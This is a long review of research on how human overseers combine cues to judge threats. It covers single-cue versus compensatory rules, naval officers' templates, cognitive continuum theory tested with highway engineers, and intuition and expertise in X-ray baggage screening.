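Bryant thinks this happened because people noticed the uniform first. If the first cue people try is very reliable, they can stop looking and keep using it. If it is unreliable, they have to try the others, and by the time they find the best one they have learned something about all four. He cites an earlier study in which people learning categories also tried the most noticeable features first.

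Bryant suggested after seeing the results that people relied on the uniform because it stood out. His evidence that it stood out came from a few participants' remarks and an informal survey of colleagues. But one version of the uniform had the Canadian military's camouflage pattern, which volunteers at a Canadian defence laboratory might already have associated with friends. Other cues probably ran against people's expectations. In Bryant's table of probabilities, friends in both sets were more likely than foes to wear a mask and to carry an AK-47. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people relied on the uniform because it was easy to see or because they already trusted it. In the aircraft experiment, where the shapes had no prior meaning, changing which cue was best had no significant effect on how many people used the best-cue rule (22 with one set and 18 with the other).

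If Bryant is right, an overseer could settle on a rule early in training based on whichever cue happened to stand out. This would do no harm while that cue was the most valid, but if it stopped working, the overseer would know little about the other cues.

### How to tell which rule someone used

Bryant inferred which rule each person used from their answers on the test contacts, using a method developed by psychologists Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer. Four cues with two values each can form 16 patterns, and on eight of these all four rules give the same answer. Bryant therefore built 60 of the 100 test contacts from patterns on which the rules differ. For each rule, he estimated how often a person made mistakes in applying it from the number of their answers that broke it. He then calculated how probable the person's answers would be if they had used that rule and made mistakes at that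 rate. If the rule gave a tie, he treated the answer as a coin toss. He assigned each person the rule that made their answers most probable.

On 20 of the test contacts, the best cue opposes the other three, as it did for the sailor's aircraft. Someone who follows the best cue on 18 of these almost certainly does not use a compensatory rule. The compensatory rules are harder to distinguish from each other. Bayes' theorem and Bryant's weighted rule differ on only 20 other contacts, where someone using the weighted rule is expected to guess.

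The method picks the best match among the rules on its list, even if the person used none of them. Suppose someone in the soldier experiment mistook the second-best cue for the best and looked at nothing else. On the 20 contacts where the best cue disagrees with the other three, this person would give the same answers as someone who counts cues. On the other 40, counting produces only ties, so no answer can contradict that rule. Bryant's formula would therefore label this person as someone who counts all four cues. It would also mislabel anyone who relied on either of the two weaker cues alone.

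People labelled as using Bayes' theorem need not have calculated any probabilities, because someone who remembered which answer was usually right for each pattern of cues would give the same answers. Bryant suggests that some people may have recognised contacts from memory, although they saw the contact in the worked example only eight times and so would have had little to remember.

The aircraft experiment may also contain a mistake. Bryant treats two of his listed test patterns as ties for the counting rule, but according to his own probabilities, all four cues agree in both. This may be a misprint. If he did use these patterns and score them as ties, some people who counted cues could have appeared to weight them.

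In the aircraft experiment, only 19 of the 48 people got the same label in both sessions, compared with about 14 expected by chance. People may have changed their approach between sessions, or the method may often have mislabelled them. Either way, it would be a mistake to treat "uses one cue" as a lasting trait of an overseer.

### Do people use all the cues automatically?

Glöckner and Betsch suggest that the mind may blend cues automatically, in which case using every cue could take less effort than picking one out. This answers an obvious objection from supporters of simple rules, that Bayes' theorem doesn't describe how people combine cues because nobody at a console multiplies eight probabilities in their head.

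Bryant's soldier experiment gives this reply some support. When people saw each picture for only half a second, half of them still used a compensatory rule, and they typically answered within 0.8 seconds of being allowed to respond, so they could evidently take in several cues quickly. But the best-cue rule was just as common with half a second as with 16 seconds, although Bryant had expected brief exposure to make a deliberate rule harder to use. In the aircraft experiment, people used much the same mixture of rules but took six to eight seconds, so we cannot tell from speed alone which rule a person is using.

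The four-second limit in the 2007 experiments had a larger effect, probably because people had to inspect the cues one at a time. Glöckner and Betsch's claim depends on free access to the cues, so an overseer under time pressure may use only one cue if each opens in a separate window, but may not if all the cues are visible together.

Bryant's 2010 experiments with a second task offer more direct evidence. In one, people briefly saw two digits of different sizes before each soldier. They had to remember the digits while they classified the soldier, and then say which was larger in value or in print. The second task slowed people who used the best-cue rule more than it slowed people who used compensatory rules, as one would expect if only the best-cue rule needs deliberate attention. But people had chosen their own rules, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The second task also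 did not make people any less likely to use the best-cue rule.

Across these experiments, many people relied on one cue and many combined several, often in the same conditions. The choice seems to have depended more on which cue they noticed and how easily they could see the rest than on how much time they had. It is therefore unlikely that everyone relies on one cue, and there is little reason to think that people normally combine cues automatically when they judge a threat.

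### How naval officers handle conflicting cues

Bryant's volunteers had at most about an hour of practice with invented cues, but the US Navy studies that Liebhaber and Feher summarise used air defence staff with an average of three and a half years at sea. Of the six main cues in those studies, the aircraft's origin mattered most, followed by its reply to the identification signal and then intelligence reports. Its radar emissions mattered least.

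The researchers calculated these weights from how often and how early people looked at each cue. The weights therefore show which cues officers pay attention to, not how valid those cues are, so an officer could follow this order exactly and still rely on the wrong cues.

The officers began by guessing the kind of aircraft, such as an airliner or a military jet. Each guess came with a *template*, which consisted of a set of cues to check, a range of expected values for each cue and a starting level of threat. Officers then compared the aircraft with the template, beginning with the most important cues. The better the aircraft fitted the template, the less threatening they judged it. They did not seem to use any of Bryant's four rules.

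When a cue did not fit, officers kept the template. In about 36% of these cases, they offered an explanation for the odd value. For example, an officer who had decided that an aircraft was an airliner might attribute a missing reply to a broken transponder. Officers also reacted more to particular cues than to the overall pattern, and an unexpected value in just one of the six main cues often changed their threat rating.

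Explaining a cue away can be sensible, because transponders do break, but doing so repeatedly is risky. A broken transponder, a navigation error and an unusual altitude may each be believable, but all three together are much less likely, and someone who considers them one at a time may never notice. Bayes' theorem accounts for this by multiplying the probabilities.

US Army researchers also concluded that people reason about causes instead of simply adding up cues. For *Determining the Requisite Components of Visual Threat Detection to Improve Operational Performance*, Zimmerman, Mueller and colleagues (2014) interviewed soldiers who had recently been deployed, observed police officers on duty and ran computer exercises. They identified three main parts of detecting a threat: watching the surroundings continuously, deciding which possible threats matter most, and working out why a suspicious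 cue is there. Working out why a cue is there can draw on knowledge that no list of cue reliabilities contains, but it can also lead people to dismiss a correct suspicion.

Liebhaber and Feher argue that officers were not simply adding up evidence, because their threat ratings did not rise with the number of cues they checked. This argument is weak because some cues make an aircraft look safer, so checking more cues can lower the total as well as raise it. Their own computer model adjusts its rating up or down for each cue. For example, a speed of 250 knots near a coast adds 0.2 to the rating, and 500 knots adds 1.8. The model checks the six main cues and continues only if one of them is unexpected.

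The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with those of 17 experienced officers. This shows that a model of this kind can imitate officers fairly well, but the reported significance level implies that the correlation is based on only about ten pairs of ratings. The correlation also does not measure accuracy, because it compares the model's ratings with the officers' opinions and not with whether the aircraft were hostile.

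### When the cue is a pattern of movement

In all these studies, the cues were readily available, but sometimes an overseer has to find the cue first by watching how something moves. *How history trails and set size influence detection of hostile intentions* tested this in experiments with a simple naval simulation.

In the first experiment, 33 online volunteers each steered a ship around a screen with six other ships. One of the six was hostile and either hunted the volunteer's ship by moving steadily closer or shadowed it by copying its movements. The other five were sailing to a destination or patrolling. About a quarter of every ship's moves were random, so the hostile ship's moves did not always reveal that it was hostile. The volunteers could make up to 35 moves before they had to say which ship was hostile and whether it was hunting or shadowing them.

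They got both answers right 62% of the time. Guessing would have given 8.3%, but they had enough information to do much better. Suppose a shadowing ship copies three moves in four, and a harmless ship makes the same move by chance one time in four. Each match then triples the odds that the ship is shadowing, and each mismatch divides them by three. Seven matches and three mismatches would multiply the odds by 81.

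To use this evidence, people have to remember how six ships responded to each of their own moves. The researchers therefore tested a memory aid, a trail showing each ship's last nine positions. Accuracy was 66% with trails and 57% without. In a second experiment, people did better when they had fewer ships to watch, and the trails helped again, but accuracy was still well below what was possible. These results suggest that memory was part of the problem, because people who cannot remember the earlier moves cannot combine them well, whichever rule they use.

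## Are people more accurate when the information shown fits the way they think?

The trails in the naval simulation showed people earlier moves that they would otherwise have had to remember. A display may also affect accuracy by changing how people think. According to Kenneth Hammond's *cognitive continuum theory*, people judge best when their way of thinking suits the task. There is fair evidence that displays can push people towards intuition or analysis, but much weaker evidence that people are more accurate when their thinking suits the task. The most direct test with a threat task contradicted that claim.

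### What the theory claims

Cognitive continuum theory places both tasks and ways of thinking on a continuum from intuition to analysis. A task's place depends on the kind of thinking its features encourage. The table lists the features that Hammond and colleagues proposed for tasks in which people get no feedback.

| Feature of the task | Encourages intuition | Encourages analysis |
|---|---|---|
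| Number of cues | More than five | Few |
| Order of display | All at once | One after another |
| Measurement | By eye, unreliable | By instrument, reliable |
| Cue values | Continuous | Either-or |
| Overlap between cues | High | Low |
| Division into steps | Left to the person | Done in advance |
| Formula or method | None available | Available |
| Best weights for the cues | Roughly equal | Unequal |
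| Relation of cues to the true state | Straight line | Curved |
| Predictability of the true state | Low | High |

Suppose the sailor sees many overlapping cues at once and has to estimate their values by eye. The estimates will vary from one look to the next, and the sailor has no method for combining them. Hammond and colleagues expect the sailor to roughly average them without being aware of it. They argue that averaging works well here because it stays fairly accurate even when the weights are wrong. If the sailor instead receives a few instrument readings, one at a time, and a formula for combining them, calculating makes sense.

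These features encourage a way of thinking without forcing it. People can still analyse a photograph if they have enough time, or glance at a table of figures if they are in a hurry.

Some of the features belong to the *surface* of the task, which is how the information looks to the person. Others belong to its *depth*, which is how the cues relate to the true state. A designer can usually change only the surface. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a logic problem, which requires analysis however it is presented. It looks like a task for analysis when written in logical symbols, but like a task for intuition when drawn as pictures.

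According to the theory, people are more accurate when the display encourages the kind of thinking the task calls for (*display–task congruence*). They are also more accurate when they actually think that way, whatever the display (*mode–task correspondence*). A sailor who works out the odds from a picture, in a task with an exact formula, has poor congruence but good correspondence. A study could therefore support one claim and not the other.

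### The highway engineers

To test the theory, Hammond and colleagues had 21 experienced highway engineers judge the beauty, safety and capacity of 40 stretches of two-lane rural road in Colorado. Each engineer spent about 20 hours on the project. The researchers chose these three tasks because they expected them to require different kinds of thinking.

| Task | True state | Thinking it should call for |
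|---|---|---|
| Beauty | Ratings by 91 members of the public | Intuitive |
| Safety | Accidents per vehicle-mile over seven years | A mixture |
| Capacity | Vehicles per hour, calculated from the profession's standard manual | Analytic |

Each engineer did every task in three ways. For the intuitive version, he watched film strips of the roads, which took about a minute per road. For the intermediate version, he saw bar graphs of eight to ten measurements, such as lane width and curves per mile, and took about 19 seconds per road. For the analytic version, he wrote a formula that would give the answer for any such road. Most engineers took about 50 minutes to write their three formulas.

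This gave nine combinations of task and display. The researchers scored each one on eight of the features in the first table and added up the scores. A combination with a higher total on this *task index* should encourage more analysis.

| Task | Film strips | Bar graphs | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 1.8 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Safety | 5.4 | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| Capacity | 7.0 | 8.6 | 9.1 |

They also scored how analytically each engineer had thought in each combination. This score, the *mode index*, was higher if his judgements were consistent, if he combined the cues in a way that simple adding could not reproduce, if he made many tiny errors and a few huge ones, and if he trusted his method more than his answers.

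The engineers' way of thinking tended to match the task. Across the nine combinations, the task index and the mode index had an average correlation of 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 19 of the 21 engineers. Both the subject of the judgement and the display affected how they thought. On the beauty task, for example, 17 engineers became more analytic, as the theory predicted, in at least two of the three comparisons between displays. By chance, 10 or 11 would be expected to do so.

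This probably overstates the effect of displays. Asking an engineer to write a formula is closer to telling him to analyse than to showing him the same information in another form. The researchers also had to measure consistency differently for formulas, because a formula always gives the same answer for the same road. They compared the formula each engineer wrote with the one he had meant to write. Part of the apparent change in thinking may therefore come from the change in measurement.

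### Did formulas beat looking?

To test whether analysis always gives the most accurate answers, Hammond and colleagues counted how many engineers did better with film strips or bar graphs than with their own formula. They repeated the count after removing the effects of inconsistent judgement and of slips in writing the formulas. The last column of the table gives the count expected if all three displays were equally good. This is two-thirds of the engineers, because the formula would be the most accurate for only a third.

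| Task | Formula beaten by another display | After removing slips and inconsistency | Expected if all displays were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Safety | 11 of 21 | 12 of 21 | 14 of 21 |
| Beauty | 3 of 21 | 14 of 21 | 14 of 21 |

Hammond and colleagues conclude that analysis does not set an upper limit on accuracy, which is true for individual engineers. But the formula was compared with two other methods, so one of them could often be more accurate even if the formula was not a worse method. On capacity and safety, this happened slightly less often than chance would suggest. On beauty, the formula was nearly always the most accurate, but its advantage disappeared once the researchers removed the effect of inconsistency. The engineers apparently knew about as much with one display as with another, but a formula made them apply their knowledge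 in the same way to every road.

Formulas also produced larger errors when they failed. Eight engineers made mistakes in their beauty formulas, seven in their safety formulas and nine in their capacity formulas. The mistakes had little effect for beauty, where the typical faulty formula gave almost the same answers as its corrected version (a correlation of 0.997). For safety and capacity, the correlations were only 0.72 and 0.67.

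One engineer meant to subtract several factors from a maximum capacity of 2,500 vehicles an hour, but wrote an extra minus sign. His answers had a correlation of −0.57 with the true capacities, so he tended to give higher capacities to roads that could carry less traffic. After the researchers corrected this and a smaller mistake, the correlation was 0.88, and he went from the least accurate engineer on the task to the most accurate. Another engineer wrote 0.8 instead of 0.08 as the weight for the cues he considered least important. His safety formula had an achievement of 0.07, and its average error was 44 on a scale he had meant to run from 0 to 32.

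An overseer who writes a rule for filtering alerts could make a similar mistake and hide the alerts that matter. But someone who knew roads would probably have noticed both engineers' mistakes after looking at a few of the answers, so the errors are a better reason to check the results of analysis by eye than to avoid analysis.

### Did a better fit improve accuracy?

To test display–task congruence, the researchers scored how well each display matched its task. The best matches (beauty from film strips, safety from bar graphs and capacity by formula) scored 2, the worst (beauty by formula and capacity from film strips) scored 0, and the rest scored 1. If congruence helps, this score should correlate positively with achievement. The average correlation was −0.18, so the engineers were slightly less accurate when the display fitted the task.

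The 1984 report nevertheless describes this result as weak support for the theory. The mistake may come from the test of mode–task correspondence, which measured the mismatch between the task index and the mode index. A negative correlation with this mismatch does support the theory, and the average was −0.37.

In a more detailed analysis, Hammond and colleagues compared the three displays within each task and acknowledged that the results "clearly disconfirm" the prediction about congruence. For capacity, the engineers' accuracy tended to follow the predicted order, with formulas best and film strips worst, but no more than 9 of the 20 were most accurate with formulas. Safety showed no clear pattern. For beauty, film strips were predicted to be best, but 18 of the 21 engineers were most accurate with a formula. This also explains the negative correlation, because judging beauty by formula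 counts as one of the worst matches.

The support for mode–task correspondence weakens in the same way when displays are compared within each task. On capacity, as predicted, 17 engineers were more accurate when they thought more analytically in at least two of the three comparisons between displays. On safety, no more engineers followed the predicted order than would be expected by chance, and on beauty the pattern was again the reverse of the prediction. The correlation of −0.37 comes from comparing all nine combinations of task and display at once, so unlike the comparisons within a task, it may partly reflect differences in difficulty between the tasks.

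Hammond and colleagues' explanation for the beauty task is that the engineers had never tried to calculate beauty before, and most could think of nothing better than adding up the factors. The public's ratings happened to follow a simple sum almost perfectly, and the cues overlapped so much that almost any sensible weights would have worked. So the engineers were using the same kind of averaging that people use intuitively, but a formula let them apply it consistently. Their beauty formulas had an average achievement of about 0.91.

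This explanation of the result is convincing, but it doesn't reconcile the result with the theory. It implies that adding up the cues consistently is more accurate than relying on a quick impression, even in the task that was supposed to suit quick impressions best. Karelaia and Hogarth found much the same when they compared judges with linear models of those judges.

The displays also differed in the quality of their information. On the beauty task, the bar graphs and formulas used cue values averaged from the estimates of 14 members of the public, who were also among the 91 people whose ratings defined beauty. An engineer watching a film strip had only his own impression of each cue. On the capacity task, the researchers calculated the right answers from measurements like those in the bar graphs, while an engineer watching the film had to judge the width of a lane by eye. In both tasks,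 therefore, engineers who were given numbers had an advantage unrelated to how they were thinking.

The order of the tasks also favoured formulas, because the engineers had already judged all the roads twice by the time they wrote one. Every engineer saw the film strips first and the bar graphs second, and wrote his formulas last, with at least a week between stages. The researchers chose this order because earlier work had shown that explicit analysis affects later intuitive judgements but not the reverse.

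### Tests with threat tasks

Dunwoody and colleagues (2000) tested the theory on a task much closer to the sailor's in *Cognitive adaptation and its consequences*. People assessed threats from several cues, shown as either icons or numbers. The researchers also varied the underlying structure of the task.

As the theory predicts, icons led people to think more intuitively than numbers did, and people who thought more analytically gave mostly very accurate answers, with a few far off. But changing the structure of the task did not affect people's thinking as predicted. Dunwoody and colleagues attribute this to the task's complexity together with people settling for answers that were good enough.

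People were also more accurate the more analytically they thought, whether or not analysis suited that version of the task. How well their thinking matched the task did not account for their accuracy. Dunwoody and colleagues suggest this was because they varied the task in quantitative ways. Presumably they mean that every version was essentially a numerical problem, so calculation helped in all of them.

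That explanation is plausible, and if it is right, they did not really test the theory's claim that intuition does best in intuitive tasks. But it is an explanation after the fact. The task index was supposed to identify in advance which tasks call for analysis, and it apparently left out the feature that mattered most. The explanation is also little help to anyone designing displays for overseers. Radar contacts come with speeds and altitudes, and network alerts come with counts and risk scores. If working with quantities is enough to make analysis the better choice, then analysis would be better for much of what overseers do.

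The way analysis was measured may also explain part of the link between analysis and accuracy. Hammond's mode index counts consistent judgement as a sign of analysis, but consistency is also a term in the lens model equation for accuracy, so a judge who becomes more consistent will usually become more accurate even if nothing else about the judge's thinking changes. If Dunwoody and colleagues measured analysis in a similar way, the people they classed as more analytic would have tended to be more accurate.

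Icons also don't always have an effect. Bryant's volunteers used much the same mixture of rules whether they saw pictures of aircraft or tables of words. The two findings need not conflict, because Bryant looked at which cues people combined, and people can combine the same cues intuitively or analytically.

*Variable Display Distributed Team Simulation* (Tang, 2001) studied displays in teams, with 251 participants. Staff members passed judgements to a leader, who made the final decision. The correct answer required adding the cues, multiplying them, or both, and the information appeared either as graphics or as numbers and text. The size of the display's effect depended on how complex the task was, and the pattern differed between staff and leaders. This fits the idea that no display is best for every task. It also suggests that a display suited to the people who read the cues may not suit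 the person who reads their reports.

### When the cues follow a curve

Schaefer (2003), in *Metacognition and Decision Making*, tested another part of the theory, the claim that features of the task determine how people think. He ran two experiments with 60 students each. The students practiced rating the threat from incoming aircraft in 120 trials, seeing the right answer after each trial and graphs of their performance after every 60. They then rated 80 more aircraft without feedback.

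For some students, the threat rose or fell in a straight line as a cue increased, while for others the relation was curved. Airspeed, for example, might follow a U-shaped curve if aircraft are suspicious when they fly much slower or much faster than an airliner. In an inverted U, the middle values are the most threatening.

According to cognitive continuum theory, curved relations encourage analysis, and Schaefer took this to mean that people would be more accurate with them. In both experiments, people were less accurate with curved relations.

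| Relation between cue and threat | Average achievement |
|---|---|
| Rising straight line | 0.75 |
| Falling straight line | 0.72 |
| U-shaped curve | 0.30 |
| Inverted U | 0.23 |

(Some of Schaefer's printed averages are above 1, which is impossible for a correlation, so he had presumably applied the transformation that researchers normally use when averaging correlations. The figures in the table convert them back.)

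Schaefer also varied other features that should have made the task more intuitive or more analytic, such as the number of cues and how much they overlapped. In the first experiment, people were more accurate in the supposedly intuitive versions. In the second, these features did not affect accuracy.

The problem may be that the tasks did not change people's thinking as intended. Schaefer checked this by asking students how confident they were in their answers and in their explanations of how they had reached them. By this measure, students in the first experiment thought more analytically with straight lines than with curves, the opposite of what the theory predicts. He found no significant differences in the second experiment. Schaefer reports that Haarbauer had also failed to confirm a prediction of the theory in 1996, finding that people in an analytic task were no better than others at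 describing how they had used the cues.

Schaefer suspects that his experiment needed to vary predictability, or how well the cues predicted the threat. It didn't because his software could not easily do so. In a pilot study where he did vary it, the results agreed with the theory. Predictability may therefore explain much of the difference between intuitive and analytic tasks in earlier work. If so, those studies may mainly show that people are more accurate when the cues are better, which we would expect without any theory about ways of thinking.

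Everyone in these experiments used the same kind of display, so the results don't show whether people are more accurate when the display fits the way they think. They are better evidence that overseers will find some cues much harder to learn than others. An overseer watching a cue whose very high and very low values are both suspicious will probably need more help than one who can follow the rule "the lower, the worse".

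Schaefer and Tang both wrote their dissertations under Robert Mahan at the University of Georgia, and Tang was one of Dunwoody's co-authors. Most of the threat-task evidence therefore comes from one group of researchers.

### Exact systems with pictures on top

Fit is a practical question in aircraft cockpits, because computers now do much of the work between the outside world and the pilot. Kathleen Mosier, a psychologist who studies cockpit automation, argues that this has changed what counts as a good judgement. She uses two standards from Hammond's (1986) *A Theoretically Based Review of Theory and Research in Judgment and Decision Making*. A judgement has *coherence* if it follows logically from the information and the rules for using it, and *correspondence* if it agrees with the true state, however the person reached it. (This is different from mode–task correspondence.) Hammond points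 out that intuition aims only at correspondence, and that people who trust it are not troubled when they cannot justify their answer.

A pilot who judges the height of the runway by looking out of the window needs correspondence, meaning a judgment that matches the world outside, and intuition may work well for this. In Mosier's view, a pilot who relies on digital systems also has to check that the readings, settings and modes are consistent with each other. This takes analysis, because an accurate reading can still lead to the wrong action if the flight computer is in the wrong mode. But designers have made cockpit displays simple and pictorial, which encourages a quick look. In Hammond's terms, the task has an intuitive surface but analytic depth.

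The sailor's console could create the same problem. Suppose the software classifies an aircraft as an airliner and draws a small airliner on the screen. The sailor can see the classification at a glance, but has to compare it with the aircraft's speed, altitude and route to judge whether it makes sense. Similarly, a security analyst who sees a single risk score of 92 beside a network alert can't tell from the score alone whether it is justified.

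Robert Patterson, a human factors researcher, argues that intuition dominates human reasoning, so designers who expect overseers to work through information step by step will probably be disappointed. He says they should build displays that work with intuition, and he has proposed a taxonomy of the ways people interact with automation that includes intuitive thinking.

Patterson may well be right about how people usually think, but thinking that way doesn't necessarily make them accurate. In Dunwoody and colleagues' study, icons made people think more intuitively, but the people who thought more analytically were more accurate. That favours Mosier's view, at least for threats that people judge from quantities. An experienced overseer might do better than those volunteers, depending on whether they have had a real chance to learn what the cues mean.

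Mosier's argument also has a weakness, because some consistency checks can be quick. A console could mark the range of speeds and altitudes at which airliners normally fly and plot the actual aircraft against it, so that a contact well outside the range would stand out immediately. The designer would have done the analysis in advance, and the sailor would only need to look. This works only for inconsistencies the designer thought of. For the others, the sailor still has to reason from the underlying values, so a picture that replaces those values is riskier than one that appears beside them.

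None of the experiments described here settles the argument, because participants judged roads or threats directly instead of checking an automated monitor's conclusions.

### Do the indices make the theory testable?

The claim that people judge best when their thinking suits the task could explain any result if tasks were classified afterwards, because any task on which intuition did better could then be called intuitive. Hammond and colleagues tried to avoid this by scoring tasks before looking at anyone's performance. Dunwoody's and Schaefer's experiments show that predictions made this way can fail.

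Researchers can still blame any failed prediction on a feature that the task index omitted or undervalued, as both Dunwoody and Schaefer did. The index gives every feature equal weight because, as Hammond and colleagues admit, nobody knew how strongly each one affects thinking. In Schaefer's first experiment, the choice between straight lines and curves explained more than four times as much of the variation in performance as all his other task features together. Researchers also use different sets of features. Hammond and colleagues counted eight, while Schaefer considered five but could not vary one of them.

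In his 1986 review, Hammond described this problem in another theory, which claims that people judge probability by how typical something seems. He quoted the psychologist Olson, who complained that unless researchers specify a task's relevant features in advance, a result that contradicts the theory on one feature will probably agree with it on another. The task index avoids this problem only if everyone agrees on its contents before the experiment.

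The measure of mismatch has a separate problem, because it subtracts one index score from the other. This makes sense only if the two scales share the same zero and units. Suppose that three tasks score 4, 5 and 6, and that a person's thinking on them scores 2, 5 and 8. The best match is on the middle task. If we add 2 to all the thinking scores, nothing about the person has changed, but the best match is now on the first task. The correlation of −0.37 between mismatch and achievement therefore depends on where the zero is, unlike the correlation of 0.51 between task and thinking.

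A fairer test would give everyone the same measurements, whichever display they used. It would measure people's style of thinking by their speed and how well they can explain their answers, but not by their consistency, which is already part of accuracy. It would also vary predictability separately from everything else. Schaefer proposes setting it at 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80 for both intuitive and analytic tasks. If people then did better on a predictable intuitive task than on an unpredictable analytic one, predictability would be the more likely cause of the differences that earlier researchers attributed to the type of task. Improving the cues would then be a more promising way to help an overseer than designing a display to match a style of thinking.

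## When is intuitive judgement of a threat more accurate than analysis?

An overseer's first impression is most likely to be accurate when the cues have kept the same meaning for a long time and the overseer has had prompt, frequent feedback on past impressions. These conditions are easier to meet in training than at work, where missed threats often go unnoticed and opponents change their methods. Experiments with airport screeners show that experienced people are much more accurate, but do not show that intuition is the reason.

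### What makes an intuition trustworthy?

Daniel Kahneman was known for studying the errors people make when they trust their intuition, and Gary Klein for studying firefighters and other experts who decide quickly and well. In a joint 2009 article, the two psychologists agreed that skilled intuition requires cues that predict what happens with some regularity, and enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. They also warned that a person's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to its accuracy.

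The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguishes between *kind* learning environments, where people get accurate feedback on cases like those they will meet later, and *wicked* ones, where the feedback is missing, late or misleading. *People's Intuitions About Intuitive Insight and Intuitive Choice* (Inbar, Cone and Gilovich, 2010) takes from Hogarth the principle that people can trust their intuitions only if they developed them in an informative environment. For example, someone who has watched many films that greatly exaggerate how much crime an ethnic group commits may get a strong gut feeling that its members are dangerous.

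An intuition based on unrepresentative experience may feel no different from a well-founded one. Inbar and colleagues point out that it takes deliberate reasoning to notice that the experience was unrepresentative. So even an overseer who relies on intuition needs some analysis to decide when to rely on it.

### Does monitoring work meet the conditions?

Overseers in most monitoring jobs get incomplete feedback because they usually investigate only the cases they find suspicious. Suppose 1,100 bags pass a screener and 100 of them contain a weapon, which is far more than any real airport would see. The screener stops 60 of the bags with weapons and 50 harmless ones. Searching these 110 bags reveals 60 correct decisions and 50 false alarms, but nobody tells the screener about the 40 bags with weapons that got through.

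A baggage screener who never finds out about missed weapons knows only about the weapons that were caught and the false alarms. Learning only from the false alarms would lead the screener to stop fewer bags and miss more weapons. The screener would also fail to learn some of the cues. If most of the missed weapons had been taken apart, for example, the screener would have little chance to learn what a dismantled weapon looks like. People who oversee an AI system have the same problem when they approve a faulty output that looks sound.

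Opponents can also change the cues. An attacker who knows what overseers look for has a reason to hide or fake it, so a cue that was right 90% of the time may become worthless, even though the overseer's impressions feel as convincing as before. Analysis that uses a checklist based on the old cues will also be wrong. But a supervisor who discovers the change can correct the checklist the same day, whereas an intuition that took hundreds of cases to develop will probably take many new cases to change.

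Training can provide the feedback that the job lacks, because the trainers know which images contain a weapon. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) notes that European rules require screeners to spend at least six hours on image training and testing every six months. It cites a study of 5,717 screeners over four years, in which detection improved quickly during about the first 50 hours of training and more slowly after that. Guns and knives also keep roughly the same shapes from year to year. Screeners can therefore develop trustworthy intuitions about the weapons they train on, but not about new kinds of weapon they have had no chance to learn.

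### Four accounts of quick judgement

Researchers disagree about how people make quick judgements, and therefore about when those judgements are accurate. According to Klein, experts recognise a case as one of a familiar type, much as people recognise a face. Research on medical images gives this some support. Chavaillaz and colleagues report that experts find more in these images than novices do, in less time and with fewer eye movements, perhaps because they take in the image as a whole.

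Gigerenzer's simple heuristics are quick because they ignore most cues, whereas Glöckner and Betsch think the mind automatically integrates all the visible cues. Inbar and colleagues mention the related idea that intuition may have an advantage when people must combine many cues under time pressure, because it can process them in parallel.

In a fourth account, intuition supplies a default answer, which deliberation may correct. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) describes one version, by the psychologist Jonathan Evans, in which people start to reason only when they notice a conflict or feel unsure. Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer show how this can fail. If a torch and a battery cost £11 together, and the torch costs £10 more than the battery, many people first think the battery costs £1, but it costs 50p.

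The table shows what each account would lead us to expect when someone judges a threat.

| Account | Speed | Accuracy | Awareness | Effect of a tight deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Fast for familiar cases, slow for strange ones | High after practice with good feedback | Knows what the case is, but not how they recognised it | Small for experts, larger for novices |
| Simple heuristics | Fast, because the person checks few cues | High if the rule suits the task | Can often state the rule | Small if the best cue is easy to find |
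| Automatic integration | Fast, even with many cues | High if the person has learned the cues | Knows the answer, but not the weights | Small if all the cues are visible |
| Default and correction | Default is fast, correction is slow | Low when the obvious answer is wrong and the person does not notice | The default feels right, and the person can explain any correction | Large when the obvious answer is wrong |

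The first three accounts all predict that a well-trained overseer can be fast and accurate, so a quick correct answer does not show which is right. Their predictions differ more when conditions change. For example, if an enemy learns to fake the best cue, the judgement of people who rely on that cue alone suffers most.

The accounts are also based on different kinds of task. Researchers who study default errors often use puzzles designed to make the first answer wrong. Klein studied people who had spent years in jobs where they could see the results of their decisions. Each account may be right about the tasks its supporters chose, so an overseer needs to know which of those tasks monitoring resembles. A threat judgement differs from the torch puzzle because it isn't designed to make the overseer's first impression wrong, and because reasoning cannot make uncertain cues certain.

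### Experienced and inexperienced screeners

Chavaillaz and colleagues compared 30 certified airport screeners with 31 students who had never screened baggage, one of whom they later excluded for very poor performance. Participants looked for a gun or a knife in grey-scale X-ray images of bags, half of which contained one. In a preliminary test of 128 images, each image disappeared after four seconds, but participants could take longer to answer. In the main test of 265 images, they could look at each image for up to 20 seconds.

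| Measure | Screeners | Students |
|---|---|---|
| d′, four-second view | 2.60 | 1.63 |
| d′, view of up to 20 seconds | 2.31 | 1.32 |
| c, view of up to 20 seconds | 0.30 | 0.47 |

The screeners were far better at telling weapons from harmless objects. In the main test, the gap in d′ was about three times the typical spread within each group. Expertise accounted for about 74% of the variation in d′ that remained after setting aside the other factors (partial eta squared = 0.74).

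Expertise had a much smaller effect on the decision threshold, with a partial eta squared of 0.08. Both groups were somewhat reluctant to report a weapon, and the students were more reluctant than the screeners. Someone with the screeners' average d′ and c would catch about 80% of the weapons and stop 7% of the harmless bags, while someone with the students' averages would catch about 58% and stop 13%.

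Half of each group could use an automated aid in the main test. Among those without it, screeners had an average d′ of 2.29 and students had an average of 1.15, so the aid does not explain the screeners' advantage.

The screeners were also well ahead of the students when they saw each image for only four seconds. Their lead in d′ was 0.97, slightly smaller than the 1.14 among people without the aid in the main test, so most of it did not depend on a longer look. The students also did not catch up when they had more time. Both results fit the recognition account. However, the two tests used different images, so the leads are only roughly comparable. The different images probably also explain why both groups scored higher with the shorter view.

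In Chavaillaz and colleagues' experiment, screeners felt less time pressure than students under the same time limit (6.6 against 11.9 on a 20-point scale) and were more confident (7.5 against 4.4 on a 10-point scale). These ratings suggest that the task came more easily to the screeners. Chavaillaz and colleagues do not report response times, but they cite an earlier study in which screeners were faster than novices.

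The groups differed in more than experience. Employers had selected the screeners as well as trained them, and they were on average 19 years older than the students. More importantly, nobody asked either group to use intuition or analysis. The screeners may have recognised weapons at a glance, searched the images more systematically, or done both.

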